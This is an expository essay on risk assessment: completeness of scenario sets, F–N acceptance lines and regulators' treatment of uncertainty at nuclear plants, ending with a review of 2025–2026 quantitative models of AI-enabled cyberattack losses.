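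Analysts who invent a failure also have no frequency for it, as with the NRC staff's example of an operator who turns off every safety system. This difficulty is greatest when someone intends harm. In *Applying the General Theory of Quantitative Risk Assessment (QRA) to Terrorism Risk*, Kaplan argued that the general theory applies "perfectly well" to terrorism and that the main difference is the question used to find scenarios. That seems too optimistic, because terrorists can read about a safeguard and choose another target, so the frequency of an attack depends on the defenses.

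### Listing what success requires

The systems engineer Yacov Haimes had developed another way of finding scenarios, hierarchical holographic modeling. The name refers to holograms, which show an object from several sides. The analyst draws a chart of the system from several viewpoints and divides each viewpoint into boxes. For a town's water supply, one viewpoint might be the equipment, with boxes for pumps and pipes, and others might be the staff, the budget and the weather.

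In *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2001), Kaplan brought such a chart into his theory by treating the whole chart as a picture of S₀. Each box describes something that has to happen for the system to succeed, such as the pumps running or the staff getting to work, and also stands for all the scenarios in which that thing does not happen. He argued that the scenarios from all the boxes together form a complete set.

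If success means that conditions 1 to n all hold, then failure means that at least one of them does not, so every failure belongs to at least one box. However, this conclusion depends on how complete the chart is. If the pumps need cooling water and no box mentions it, a loss of cooling water might still count as a failure of the pumps, but nothing on the chart would prompt the analyst to think of it.

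The boxes can also overlap. Suppose that the pumps fail in one year out of 100, that the staff cannot reach the plant in two years out of 100, and that storms cause both problems in one year out of 200. Adding the first two frequencies gives 0.03 a year, but the town loses its water only 0.01 + 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.025 times a year. To avoid counting storms twice, the analyst has to assign each one to a single box before adding frequencies, and the chart does not show which.

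The method can produce an unmanageable number of scenarios. Haimes, Kaplan and Lambert (2002), in *Risk Filtering, Ranking, and Management Framework Using Hierarchical Holographic Modeling*, proposed an eight-phase procedure that starts with the chart. Analysts first screen hundreds of scenarios by judgment and calculate numbers only after setting priorities. Some such screening is unavoidable, but if analysts wrongly dismiss a scenario at the start, it never gets a frequency.

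### The "true" set of scenarios

Fitting Haimes's charts into the theory exposed an awkwardness in the 1981 definition, which takes risk to be the set of triplets. Event trees, HAZOP and holographic charts can produce different lists of scenarios for the same plant. Because the scenarios are part of the triplets, the same plant can then have a different risk under each method. Kaplan and colleagues did not think this was a problem in practice, but they wanted a definition that did not depend on the method.

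They defined risk in terms of a "true" set of scenarios that belongs to the problem itself. In symbols, the risk is

R = {(S_α, L_α, X_α)},

where L is the likelihood, X is the consequence, and α runs over every possible scenario, of which there are infinitely many. The list that an analyst draws up is a finite approximation to this set. Two teams with different lists therefore have two approximations to one risk, and each can ask which of the other's scenarios it should add.

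This made risk less relative to the observer than it was in the 1981 definition. The rattlesnake in the mailbox is now a possible scenario whether or not the man has thought of it, and his own list is a poor approximation of the full set. Only the likelihoods still depend on what the observer knows. This seems to be an improvement, because a reviewer who finds a missing scenario can now call the study's list incomplete, not merely different from the reviewer's own.

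However, calling a list of scenarios an approximation does not show how good it is. When a staircase approximates a smooth risk curve, the analyst can divide the categories more finely and see the staircase converge. If the analyst has considered only pipe breaks, finer categories will show that 5-inch breaks need both pumps, but not that a fire can disable the pumps. Nobody can measure how far a list is from the true set of scenarios, because that would require having the true set.

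### What a complete partition does not guarantee

Some later researchers have tried to generate the whole partition by computer. Colombo, in *The Holistic Risk Analysis and Modelling (HoRAM) method*, argues that most of the usual methods cannot guarantee a complete partition. Fault trees, for example, contain only failures, so they leave out scenarios in which some systems fail and others work. In theory only event trees are complete by construction, but people cannot draw a complete one by hand for a complicated system. In Colombo's method, the analyst picks the variables and describes how they depend on one another, and an algorithm generates every combination.

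Colombo treats a total probability of one as the sign that a partition is complete. This is a useful check for lost branches, but it cannot detect a variable that the analyst left out. In an event tree with one fork for electric power and another for the pumps, the probabilities add up to one even if the analyst overlooked fire or gave the pumps the wrong chance of failing. The algorithm makes the partition complete only for the variables it receives.

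Garrick became more critical of incomplete studies late in his career. In *The Starr/Garrick Special Symposium on Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2001), his summary of a meeting of leading risk analysts, he noted that studies tended to imply a wider scope than they had, so the public might think an analyst had considered every threat rather than only one or a few. Garrick and Johnson (2015), in *Employing the Risk Sciences to Improve the Performance of Complex Engineered Systems*, wrote that computers could now handle almost any level of complexity, so the main difficulty was including all the important contributors in the set of scenarios. They defined a complete set as one with all the scenarios, "or at least all of the important ones". This is a sensible aim, but an analyst cannot know that a missing scenario is unimportant without thinking of it first.

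By 2018 Garrick considered incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. In a conference talk, *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) said the profession already had the skill to make its assessments more complete but did not use it. He blamed owners who did only what the regulations required. If he were responsible for a ten-billion-dollar plant, he said, he would want to know about harm outside the site, several reactors failing together, damaged roads and power lines, sabotage, and how operators might recover from an accident.

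Everything on Garrick's wish list is a known omission that an owner could fix by paying for more analysis. Kaplan and Garrick had created the "other" category for scenarios nobody had thought of, and more spending is less certain to help with those. Real accidents often fall between these two cases. At Three Mile Island, analysts had identified the right category of accident but had not foreseen what the operators would do.

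The accident at Fukushima in March 2011 involved a similar gap. After the tsunami, Unit 1 lost the ability to remove the heat its fuel kept producing. Garrick attributed this to a failure to understand how the valves' safety logic would work in a damaged plant. Unit 1 had a condenser that could cool the reactor without pumps, but its designers had made the valves close if the control circuits lost power, as a precaution against a broken pipe. An event tree with one fork for whether cooling works would have had a branch for this accident, but to give it the right probability, the analyst would have had to trace the wiring and notice that losing power could itself shut off the cooling. Garrick added that analysts often neglect the timing and order of the steps operators take to lower the pressure in a reactor and vent the containment. He hoped that new simulations of operators and equipment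 acting together would help, but in 2018 nobody had yet tested them in industry.

Incompleteness also matters more as a plant gets safer. Garrick and Johnson described a two-reactor plant whose designers used risk assessment to find the leading causes of core melt, fixed them, and repeated the analysis. By the fourth round, the estimated frequency of core melt had fallen to 6 percent of its original value. Garrick and Johnson compared this to taking the biggest rocks out of a pool, which lowers the water and exposes other rocks.

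The unlisted scenarios still contribute to the risk. Suppose the listed scenarios at such a plant began with a combined frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and the unlisted ones with 10⁻⁵, about 9 percent of the total. If the repairs reduce the listed frequency to 6 × 10⁻⁶ and leave the unlisted frequency unchanged, the owner will report a 17-fold improvement, but the true frequency will have fallen only about sevenfold, from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. The unlisted scenarios now make up more than 60 percent of the risk of a core melt, so another search for missing scenarios may well be worth more than a fifth round of repairs.

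## Testing an uncertain risk curve against an acceptance line

Repairs can lower a risk curve, but an owner or regulator still has to decide when it is low enough. One way is to require the curve to stay below an acceptance line drawn on the plot. Kaplan and Garrick doubted that anyone could call a risk acceptable without considering its benefits and the alternatives, but several governments have drawn such lines. Most apply to F–N curves, which are risk curves that measure harm by the number of deaths, N. According to TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, F–N curves began in the nuclear industry in the 1960s, and engineers now use them to limit risks in many industries. A single curve is simple to test, but a family may have some curves below the line and others above it, so the regulator also needs a rule for deciding whether the family passes.

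### What the slope of a line means

In 1967 Farmer proposed limiting how often a reactor could release a given amount of radioactive iodine. Beninson and Lindell (1980), in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, described Farmer's line as joining all the points where frequency multiplied by harm has the same value. On logarithmic axes, such a line has a slope of −1, so each tenfold increase in harm requires a tenfold fall in frequency. An example is

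C(n) = 0.01 ÷ n per year,

which allows accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 1,000 years and those with 100 or more once in 10,000 years. With a slope of −2, each tenfold increase in deaths requires a hundredfold fall in frequency. A regulator who chooses the steeper line treats one accident with 100 deaths as worse than ten accidents with 10 deaths each.

Beninson and Lindell complained that people confused two uses of these lines: plotting each scenario as a separate point, and first adding the scenarios into a risk curve. Suppose that accidents killing 100 people happen 0.0005 times a year, five times the limit on the example line. If an analyst divides them by cause into ten equal scenarios, each point is at 0.00005, below the line. On the risk curve, the ten frequencies are added back together and the total still exceeds the limit. For separate points, Beninson and Lindell proposed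 lowering the line in proportion to the number of scenarios, so that their total expected harm could not exceed the limit.

### The Dutch, British and Hong Kong criteria

For a hazardous site such as a chemical works, the long-standing Dutch criterion was 0.001 ÷ n² per year, starting at 10 deaths. Hong Kong's upper line is 0.001 ÷ n, and accidents with more than 1,000 deaths are unacceptable at any frequency. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, set a single point. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. Analysts often draw a line with a slope of −1 through this point, which gives the example line, 0.01 ÷ n.

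| Deaths | Dutch line, per year | Hong Kong upper line, per year | British point extended, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| 100 or more | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 or more | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |

A site where accidents with 100 or more deaths had a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year would pass in Hong Kong and Britain but exceed the Dutch line by a factor of 50. The difference was smaller in practice because Dutch authorities used their line as a guide and could approve a site above it if they gave reasons.

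In Britain and Hong Kong, an operator whose risk falls below the upper line may still have to reduce it. The consultancy Risktec describes the usual framework as an unacceptable region at the top, a broadly acceptable region at the bottom, and a region between them where the operator must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Hong Kong's lower line is 100 times below its upper one. Near the top of the middle region, an operator can refuse a safety measure only if it is impracticable or its cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

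None of the three criteria specifies which percentile curve, or what share of a family of curves, must lie below the line. Assessors normally compare a single calculated curve with the line. The Dutch required assessors to use the same computer program and standard failure rates, which made sites comparable but meant that any error in those rates affected every result. British guidance advises giving more weight to the possible consequences when the likelihood is very uncertain. Hong Kong's guidelines leave the treatment of uncertainty largely to the assessor.

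### The NRC's choice of the mean

American regulators considered acceptance lines but did not adopt one. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes several early proposals. General Atomic, a reactor company, suggested a line that allowed 100 later cancer deaths at a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and a stricter one that allowed 0.1 at the same frequency.

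The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, sent the Commission a trial set of goals in 1980. It expected independent estimates of the same risk to differ significantly, so it set its limits on expected values, which reflect some of the uncertainty. It also proposed separate limits on damage to the fuel and on the chance of a large release if the fuel was damaged, so that badly underestimating one could not make up for failing to meet the limit on the other.

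The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, also set its proposed goals as mean values and cautioned that higher limits would suit more conservative estimates. A limit of 10⁻⁴ is stricter when applied to a 95th percentile than to a median, so how strict a limit is depends on which statistic it applies to.

In 1986 the Commission adopted two numerical objectives. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of early death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of cancer death from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. In current guidance for new types of reactors, these objectives become 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year. Because the objectives limit individual risk, a plant near a city and one near a village can both meet them even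 if their F–N curves are very different.

The Commission chose mean estimates for checking these objectives, but added that this choice "does not however resolve the need to quantify" the important uncertainties. The agency's staff later explained that the goals account for uncertainty implicitly because they apply to the mean of the distribution (NRC, 1999). The advisory committee had complained in March 1986 that it saw no appropriate guidance for including uncertainty in decisions.

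In 1990 the NRC decided that the uncertainties were still too large for numerical objectives to serve as licensing requirements, and told its staff to use the objectives mainly for judging regulations. A mean core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year became a benchmark. The 1986 policy had also suggested a limit of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for a "large release" of radioactive material, but in 1993 the staff gave up trying to define the term after finding that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives.

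### One plant under several rules

Suppose that an acceptance line allows accidents with 100 or more deaths at a frequency of 0.0001 a year, as the example line does. At an invented plant, the frequency is 0.00002 with probability 0.9 or 0.002 with probability 0.1. The mean is

0.9 × 0.00002 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.000218 a year.

| What the regulator compares | Value at the plant | Requirement | Result |
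|---|---|---|---|
| Median frequency | 0.00002 | 0.0001 or less | Pass |
| Mean frequency | 0.000218 | 0.0001 or less | Fail |
| 95th percentile frequency | 0.002 | 0.0001 or less | Fail |
| Probability of compliance | 90 percent | 90 percent or more | Pass |

The median is the easiest rule to defend against the objection that it exaggerates the risk, because the frequency is as likely to be below it as above. But a regulator who uses it ignores everything in the upper half of the distribution. The plant would still pass if the higher frequency were one accident a year, as long as its probability stayed at 0.1.

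The 95th percentile is often a stricter test than the mean, but not always. The mean exceeds the limit when the higher frequency has a probability above about 4 percent, while the 95th percentile exceeds it only when that probability is above 5 percent. At 4.5 percent, the mean is 0.000109, just over the limit, and the 95th percentile is 0.00002, which is under it.

### Arguments over the mean

The best argument for testing the mean is that it leads to the same decisions as comparing expected harm. The 100-death accident causes an average of 100 × 0.000218 = 0.0218 deaths a year at the invented plant. A second plant with a known frequency of 0.000218 has practically the same probability of such an accident next year. A regulator who tested medians would order repairs at the second plant and none at the first, although the repairs would prevent the same expected number of deaths. A regulator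 can also add the means for several plants to get their total risk, which doesn't work with percentiles.

The main objection to using the mean is that one extreme opinion can decide the result. The same objection applied to averaging the NRC's expert panels. The 0.1 in the example might represent one expert in ten, with the other nine giving 0.00002. The mean then exceeds the limit whenever the tenth expert gives a frequency above 0.00082, no matter how confident the others are. If the tenth gives 0.02, the mean rises to about 0.002, 20 times the limit, while the median stays at 0.00002.

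This sensitivity is useful if the tenth expert has noticed something the others missed but harmful if they have made a mistake, so it makes sense to find out why the expert disagrees before applying any rule. If a study showed that the higher frequency was impossible for the invented plant, the mean would fall to 0.00002 and the plant would pass under every rule.

A regulator can also require a margin. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed an upper bound on risk and a much lower design target, with the gap between them as an allowance for uncertainty. A frequency cannot be negative, so the probability that it is at least ten times its mean is at most 10 percent. If the mean is a tenth of the limit, the probability of compliance is therefore at least 90 percent, whatever the shape of the distribution.

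### Arguments over upper percentiles

An upper percentile suits a regulator who thinks that approving a dangerous plant is a much worse mistake than delaying a safe one. It is also less sensitive than the mean to a single extreme estimate, as long as that estimate has less weight than the tail above the percentile. In the example, the 90th percentile is 0.00002 and the 95th is 0.002, so whether the plant passes depends on which of these two customary percentiles the regulator uses, and the risk analysis cannot settle that choice.

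Paté-Cornell argues that preferences should influence the decision but not the risk estimate that precedes it. She also warns that the expected value is not enough for a risk-averse decision maker, who gives the extremes more weight. A regulator can respect both points by asking analysts for the whole distribution and announcing, as a separate policy, which percentile to compare with the acceptance line. If analysts instead choose cautious inputs at each step and report the result as their estimate, nobody can tell how much caution it contains.

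Percentile rules also reward understating uncertainty. Suppose analysts fit a log-normal distribution with a median of 0.00002 a year. If they put the 95th percentile at ten times the median, it is 0.0002 and the plant fails the test. The plant would pass if they put it at four times the median, or 0.00008. An owner who pays for the study would therefore have a reason to prefer the more confident analysts. The Lewis committee's complaint about WASH-1400 shows that even a competent team can easily make its ranges too narrow.

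Narrowing the range also lowers the mean, in this example from about 0.000053 to 0.000029, a smaller change than in the 95th percentile. For very wide distributions, the mean is at least as sensitive to the width as the 95th percentile is. Only the median is unaffected, because it does not depend on the width.

### Arguments over the probability of compliance

A regulator who publishes a 90 percent probability of compliance, rather than a bare "pass", tells the public that the analysts see a one in ten chance that the plant is over the limit. People can then argue about whether 90 percent is enough. At a single size of harm, though, requiring a 95 percent probability of compliance is the same test as requiring the 95th percentile to be at or below the limit, so the incentive to understate uncertainty remains.

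The probability of compliance also does not reflect the size of a breach. A plant might have a frequency of accidents with 100 or more deaths of 0.00011 with probability 0.9 and 0.00001 with probability 0.1. Its probability of compliance is only 10 percent, but the likely breach is small and the mean is exactly 0.0001. The plant with a 90 percent probability of compliance has a mean more than twice as high. A regulator who compared the two plants by probability of compliance would rank the one with more expected deaths first.

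### Passing at every point but not as a whole

An acceptance line sets limits for many sizes of harm, so the regulator must also decide whether to test a plant against those limits separately or together. Suppose a plant is in one of three possible states. The line allows accidents with 10 or more deaths at a frequency of 0.001 a year, and accidents with 100 or more deaths at 0.0001 a year.

| | Probability | 10 deaths or more, per year | 100 deaths or more, per year |
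|---|---|---|---|
| Complies everywhere | 0.8 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Crosses the line at 10 deaths | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.00005 |
| Crosses the line at 100 deaths | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |
| 90th percentile curve | | 0.0008 | 0.00005 |
| Mean curve | | 0.00078 | 0.000085 |
| Acceptance line | | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The probability of compliance is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 at both 10 and 100 deaths, and the 90th percentile and mean curves both lie below the line at these points. But the probability that the plant's true curve lies below the line everywhere is 0.8. A regulator who required 90 percent confidence that the plant met the criterion would pass it if they checked the 90th percentile curve, but fail it if they added up the probabilities of the curves that lie entirely below the line.

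If the same state crossed the line at both points, the whole curve would comply with a probability of 0.9. Distinguishing this case from one in which different states cross at the two points requires counting whole curves. With 200 equally probable curves and a required probability of 95 percent, no more than 10 curves may cross the line.

Counting the curves that cross the acceptance line gives only an estimate of the probability of compliance. If the true probability is 95 percent and the 200 curves come from ordinary random draws, usually about 4 to 16 of them will cross, which gives an estimate between 92 and 98 percent. A regulator should therefore give little weight to the difference between 94 and 95 percent.

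Testing the whole curve more literally follows a rule that a risk curve must stay below a line. But this test treats a curve that crosses the line slightly at one point the same as one far above it everywhere.

### The case against criterion lines

Some critics think the lines themselves are a mistake. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that they can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restated the argument with formulas. They measured how intolerable a system is by

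v = the largest value of F(n) ÷ C(n) at any number of deaths n,

where F(n) is the system's exceedance frequency and C(n) is the line. The system passes if v is 1 or less. Someone who uses the line to choose between systems picks the one with the smallest v, which decision theorists call a minimax rule. It considers only the worst point on each curve and ignores the rest.

Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, found that two systems can be equally acceptable under a line and differ in risk by a factor of 7.5. Simple arithmetic gives the same factor for a line with a slope of −1 that ends at 1,000 deaths. On the example line, a plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people with a frequency of 0.0001 a year has 0.01 expected deaths a year. If a plant's curve touches the line at every number of deaths up to 1,000, its expected deaths are

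0.01 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ... + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075 a year.

Both plants pass when v = 1. The first plant fails if its frequency rises by a tenth, even though its expected deaths are still only about a seventh of the second plant's.

Evans and Verlander thought inconsistency was the more serious fault. In their example, one system has 0.1 accidents a year with 10 deaths each, and another has 0.01 accidents a year with 100 deaths each. The line for each is 1 ÷ n, and both systems are exactly on it. If an assessor treats them as one system, the consistent line is the sum of their lines, 2 ÷ n. The combined frequency of 10 or more deaths is 0.11 a year, so v is 0.11 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.55. The combined system is therefore well inside the limit, although neither system has changed.

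The effect can reverse a decision. If both accident frequencies were 50% higher, each system would fail with v = 1.5, but together they would pass with v = 0.825. If an assessor instead applied the line for one system, 1 ÷ n, to the combined system, it would fail with v = 1.1 even at the original frequencies. The owner could then pass by splitting the site into two legal entities.

Evans and Verlander recommended choosing the option with the smallest expected disutility, a weighted average harm much like Kaplan and Garrick's "figures of demerit". If the thresholds are expected harms, they can be added, so two systems that are each just tolerable separately are also just tolerable together.

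A regulator could reply that the line is only a screen, and that operators below it must still reduce the risk where the cost is reasonable. This answers much of the complaint about ignoring the rest of the curve, which can be considered in the ALARP judgment. It does not help an owner whose plant narrowly fails at one point. The regulator could also fix in advance what counts as one system, such as a single licensed site. That prevents owners from redrawing the boundaries, but the regulator's choice of boundaries still affects which systems pass.

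Beninson and Lindell's earlier paper raises a more basic objection to relying on expected harm. In a German reactor study, one accident would expose the public to a total radiation dose of 420 million man-rem (the sum of everyone's individual doses). Its probability was 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per reactor-year, so the expected dose was about 0.008 man-rem a year. The actual dose in any year would be either zero or 420 million man-rem. Beninson and Lindell concluded that expected harm is not a meaningful basis for comparison at such low probabilities, and that large consequences might deserve extra weight.

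That is a good reason to weight large accidents more heavily, which expected disutility allows. It is a weaker reason to return to acceptance lines, because someone also has to choose a line's slope. In its trial goals, the NRC's advisory committee raised the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so an accident with 100 deaths counted as about 250. Someone has to defend such a choice under either approach, but the choice is easier to see when it is stated as a weight.

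Expected disutility does not determine how to treat a family of curves. Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, showed that the usual disutilities represent aversion to disasters but not to uncertainty about accident frequencies, because they depend only on the mean curve. A plant with a known frequency of 0.000218 therefore scores the same as the invented plant with the uncertain frequency.

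The equal scores are reasonable for one plant in one year. For ten plants of the same design running for 40 years each, the probability of two or more 100-death accidents is about 0.4 percent if the frequency is known to be 0.000218. If the frequency is uncertain but the same at all ten plants, the probability is about 1.9 percent. Bedford outlined a disutility that can rate the uncertain design as worse, using one parameter for dislike of disasters and another for dislike of risk.

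### What the NRC asks for now

The NRC's safety goal policy has not changed since 1986. In 2000 and 2001 the staff recommended adding the core damage benchmark and one of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year for large early releases, but the Commission declined to issue a revised statement. The agency still uses both figures when a plant's owner proposes a change. Owners of plants above either figure should propose only changes that lower that frequency or leave it unchanged.

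For new types of reactors, the NRC endorsed an industry method in 2020 that looks more like Farmer's. Designers plot groups of similar accidents by frequency and radiation dose at the site boundary, and compare the points with a target line. One point on the line is 750 rem over 30 days at a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per plant-year. The staff cautioned that the target is not a regulatory limit. Since each group is a separate point, a designer could move points below the line by dividing the groups more finely. But designers also add up the risk from all the accidents and compare the total with the two health objectives.

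In 2026 the agency finished a new licensing framework, Part 53. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reported that the final version changed an earlier proposal on health objectives. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a fixed dose limit of 25 rem still applies to certain standard accidents used in design, while applicants use comprehensive risk metrics to show sufficient safety against other events. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that applicants propose both the metrics and the matching objectives. Reviewers will need to check which statistic an applicant compares with its objective, because the invented plant's median would meet a limit of 0.0001 even though its mean is more than ten times the median.

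## How AI risk models state uncertainty in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who estimate harm from artificial intelligence have borrowed expert panels and probability distributions from reactor safety. The most detailed models they published in 2025 and 2026 still lack a risk curve, although some of the researchers started from Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 paper. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues cited the risk triplet when they defined AI risk. They argued that testing whether an AI system can write malware measures a source of risk, not the risk itself. They also thought uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic, because there is little record of past harm and developers cannot fully explain how their systems work. If so, a single risk curve would leave out most of the uncertainty.

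### From test scores to yearly losses

Several of the same researchers, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, turned this into a six-step procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Analysts first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. They split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the loss from each success. They estimate these factors for a world without useful AI, using past incidents where they can. They then pick benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, that bear on each factor. Experts estimate what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder. Finally, the analysts combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, repeating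 the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the experts' distributions.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the strongest state hackers. They published detailed working for one of them. In this scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal data, encrypt files and demand a ransom. Without AI, the most likely values were 10 groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a success rate of 6.4 percent and a loss of $0.8 million per success:

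10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The success rate is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, including getting into the network (60 percent) and encrypting the files (80 percent). The first three factors give a frequency of 128 successful attacks a year, so the scenario fits Kaplan and Garrick's triplet. The inputs are rough. The analysts estimated 10 groups by assuming that 700 gangs rent ransomware and multiplying by four fractions, such as the share that target companies of this size. Their 5th and 95th percentiles for the number of groups were 1 and 40.

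The study compared this baseline with two levels of AI. At the middle level, attackers have the best systems of October 2025, which solved 55 percent of the hacking-contest puzzles in the Cybench benchmark and 12.5 percent of the real software flaws in the BountyBench benchmark. At the top level, they have a system that can solve everything in both. AI systems have improved since then, so the middle level no longer represents the best available. These are the yearly losses for the ransomware scenario.

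| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that solves both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th in the first row and about 100 times in the second. A log-normal distribution with the first row's percentiles would have a mean of about $450 million, more than four times the most likely value given in that row.

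### People and simulated experts

Of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached, nine estimated the effect of AI in the ransomware scenario. Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken thousands of estimates, so for the others the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert reviewed its answers for implausible values. The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, and the figures in the table come from the simulated experts.

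The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts expected AI to increase the total loss by much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. Only the human experts' distributions developed longer upper tails as the AI improved. The ranges for the other eight scenarios are therefore probably too narrow.

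With the best AI systems of October 2025, the estimated mean loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative increase for invoice fraud. It was below the baseline for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues gave two reasons for these falls. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of the time might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. They also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the lopsided ones in the baseline, which lowers the mean. For example, if the number of attackers is 10 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1, the mean is 19. An estimator who replaces this with "about 11" raises the most likely value but cuts the mean by two-fifths. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore came from the estimators' confidence rather than from any change in the attackers.

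The simulation handles disagreement between experts well. In each run it picks one expert at random and uses all of that expert's estimates, so a pessimist's high numbers stay together. If it picked an expert separately for each factor, it would often combine one expert's high estimate with another's low one, and the range of results would be too narrow.

### What the uncertainty plot shows

The study's main plot of uncertainty has a panel for each scenario, with mean annual loss on the horizontal axis and a probability density for each of the three levels of AI. The densities show how uncertain the experts are about the average loss. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the plot reduces each risk curve in the family to its expected harm and shows the distribution of those values.

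Neither the study's main text nor its detailed example contains an exceedance curve. According to the methods paper, this is because each run draws one value for every factor and multiplies them, so all the randomness represents state-of-knowledge uncertainty and none represents variation from year to year. The experts' ranges also concern averages. The instructions to the simulated experts asked for confidence in the estimate, "not reflecting variance within a population".

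Two invented scenarios show what this leaves out.

| | Many small thefts | A rare power outage |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per event | $100,000 | $10 billion |
| Frequency per year, two equally likely values | 500 or 1,500 | 0.005 or 0.015 |
| Mean annual loss | $50 million or $150 million | $50 million or $150 million |
| Probability of losing over $1 billion next year | Practically zero | About 1 percent |

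The two scenarios would look identical on the study's plot, which keeps the uncertainty about the frequencies but averages ordinary years together with catastrophic ones. An insurer or an emergency planner would treat the two scenarios very differently.

The plot is also easy to misread. The 95th percentile of $1.75 billion means that the experts' combined distribution gives a 5 percent probability to an average annual loss above that figure, not that one year in 20 will be that bad. The methods paper's abstract says the method can give the probability that annual damage will exceed some amount, while its introduction gives an example of 90 percent confidence that the *expected* annual damage will exceed $1 billion. The method supports only the second kind of claim. For the invented power outage, there is a 50 percent probability that the expected annual loss is above $120 million, but only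 about a 1 percent probability that next year's loss is above that amount.

Averaging matters more in some scenarios than in others. If there are an average of 128 successful ransomware attacks a year, and they are independent of one another, the number would fall between about 105 and 150 in most years, so the average would be a good guide to a single year. The attacks may not be independent, however, because one flaw in widely used software could expose hundreds of companies at once. In another of the nine scenarios, state hackers cut off power to about a million customers of a large American electric utility and cause billions of dollars in damage. Averaging years with and without such an attack gives a figure that doesn't describe either kind of year.

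Murray and colleagues acknowledged the gap, writing that losses per attack probably have a long upper tail, that analysts should model this tail separately, and that decision makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss. The methods paper lists two-level simulation as a possible remedy. This method would simulate many years for each draw of the uncertain factors, so each draw would give one risk curve, as each run did in the NRC's 1990 study.

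The second level would be easy to program, but it would need an estimate of how much the loss varies from one attack to the next, which the experts did not give. Some of that variation may have entered the existing ranges by accident. The range for a company's recovery costs was supposed to describe ignorance about an average, but the analysts who set it allowed for price changes over the coming year and pointed to large swings between past years, which are partly changes over time.

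The models also have no counterpart to Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. Networks like these often include a "leak" term, a small probability that the event happens by some route the analyst left out. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledged leaving out some routes.

### Other adaptations of reactor methods

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI in 2025 without asking for exact probabilities. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, trace how each could lead to harm, and place each result in a band for likelihood and a band for severity. Bands are quicker to agree on than distributions, but they are hard to add up. If 20 scenarios each have a frequency between one in 1,000 and one in 100 a year, each may look minor, but their combined frequency is between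 one in 50 and one in five a year.

A third approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which each cause's probability depends on the causes that feed into it. Krystal Jackson and colleagues proposed such a network to estimate whether AI-enabled cyberattacks would cross a threshold that calls for government action. If the threshold is a level of harm, the result is one point on a risk curve. The network can represent different kinds of uncertainty separately, so in principle it could also provide the distribution at that point.

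Jackson later helped organize a workshop of 22 experts on these methods. The resulting report, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, compares the scenario method with the network. Wisakanto and people who had worked on both methods helped write it, so the difficulties it lists come from people who favor modeling. They thought that reactor methods work because engineers can specify a reactor's failures in advance, and that engineers cannot do this for AI systems that perform many kinds of tasks in open-ended settings.

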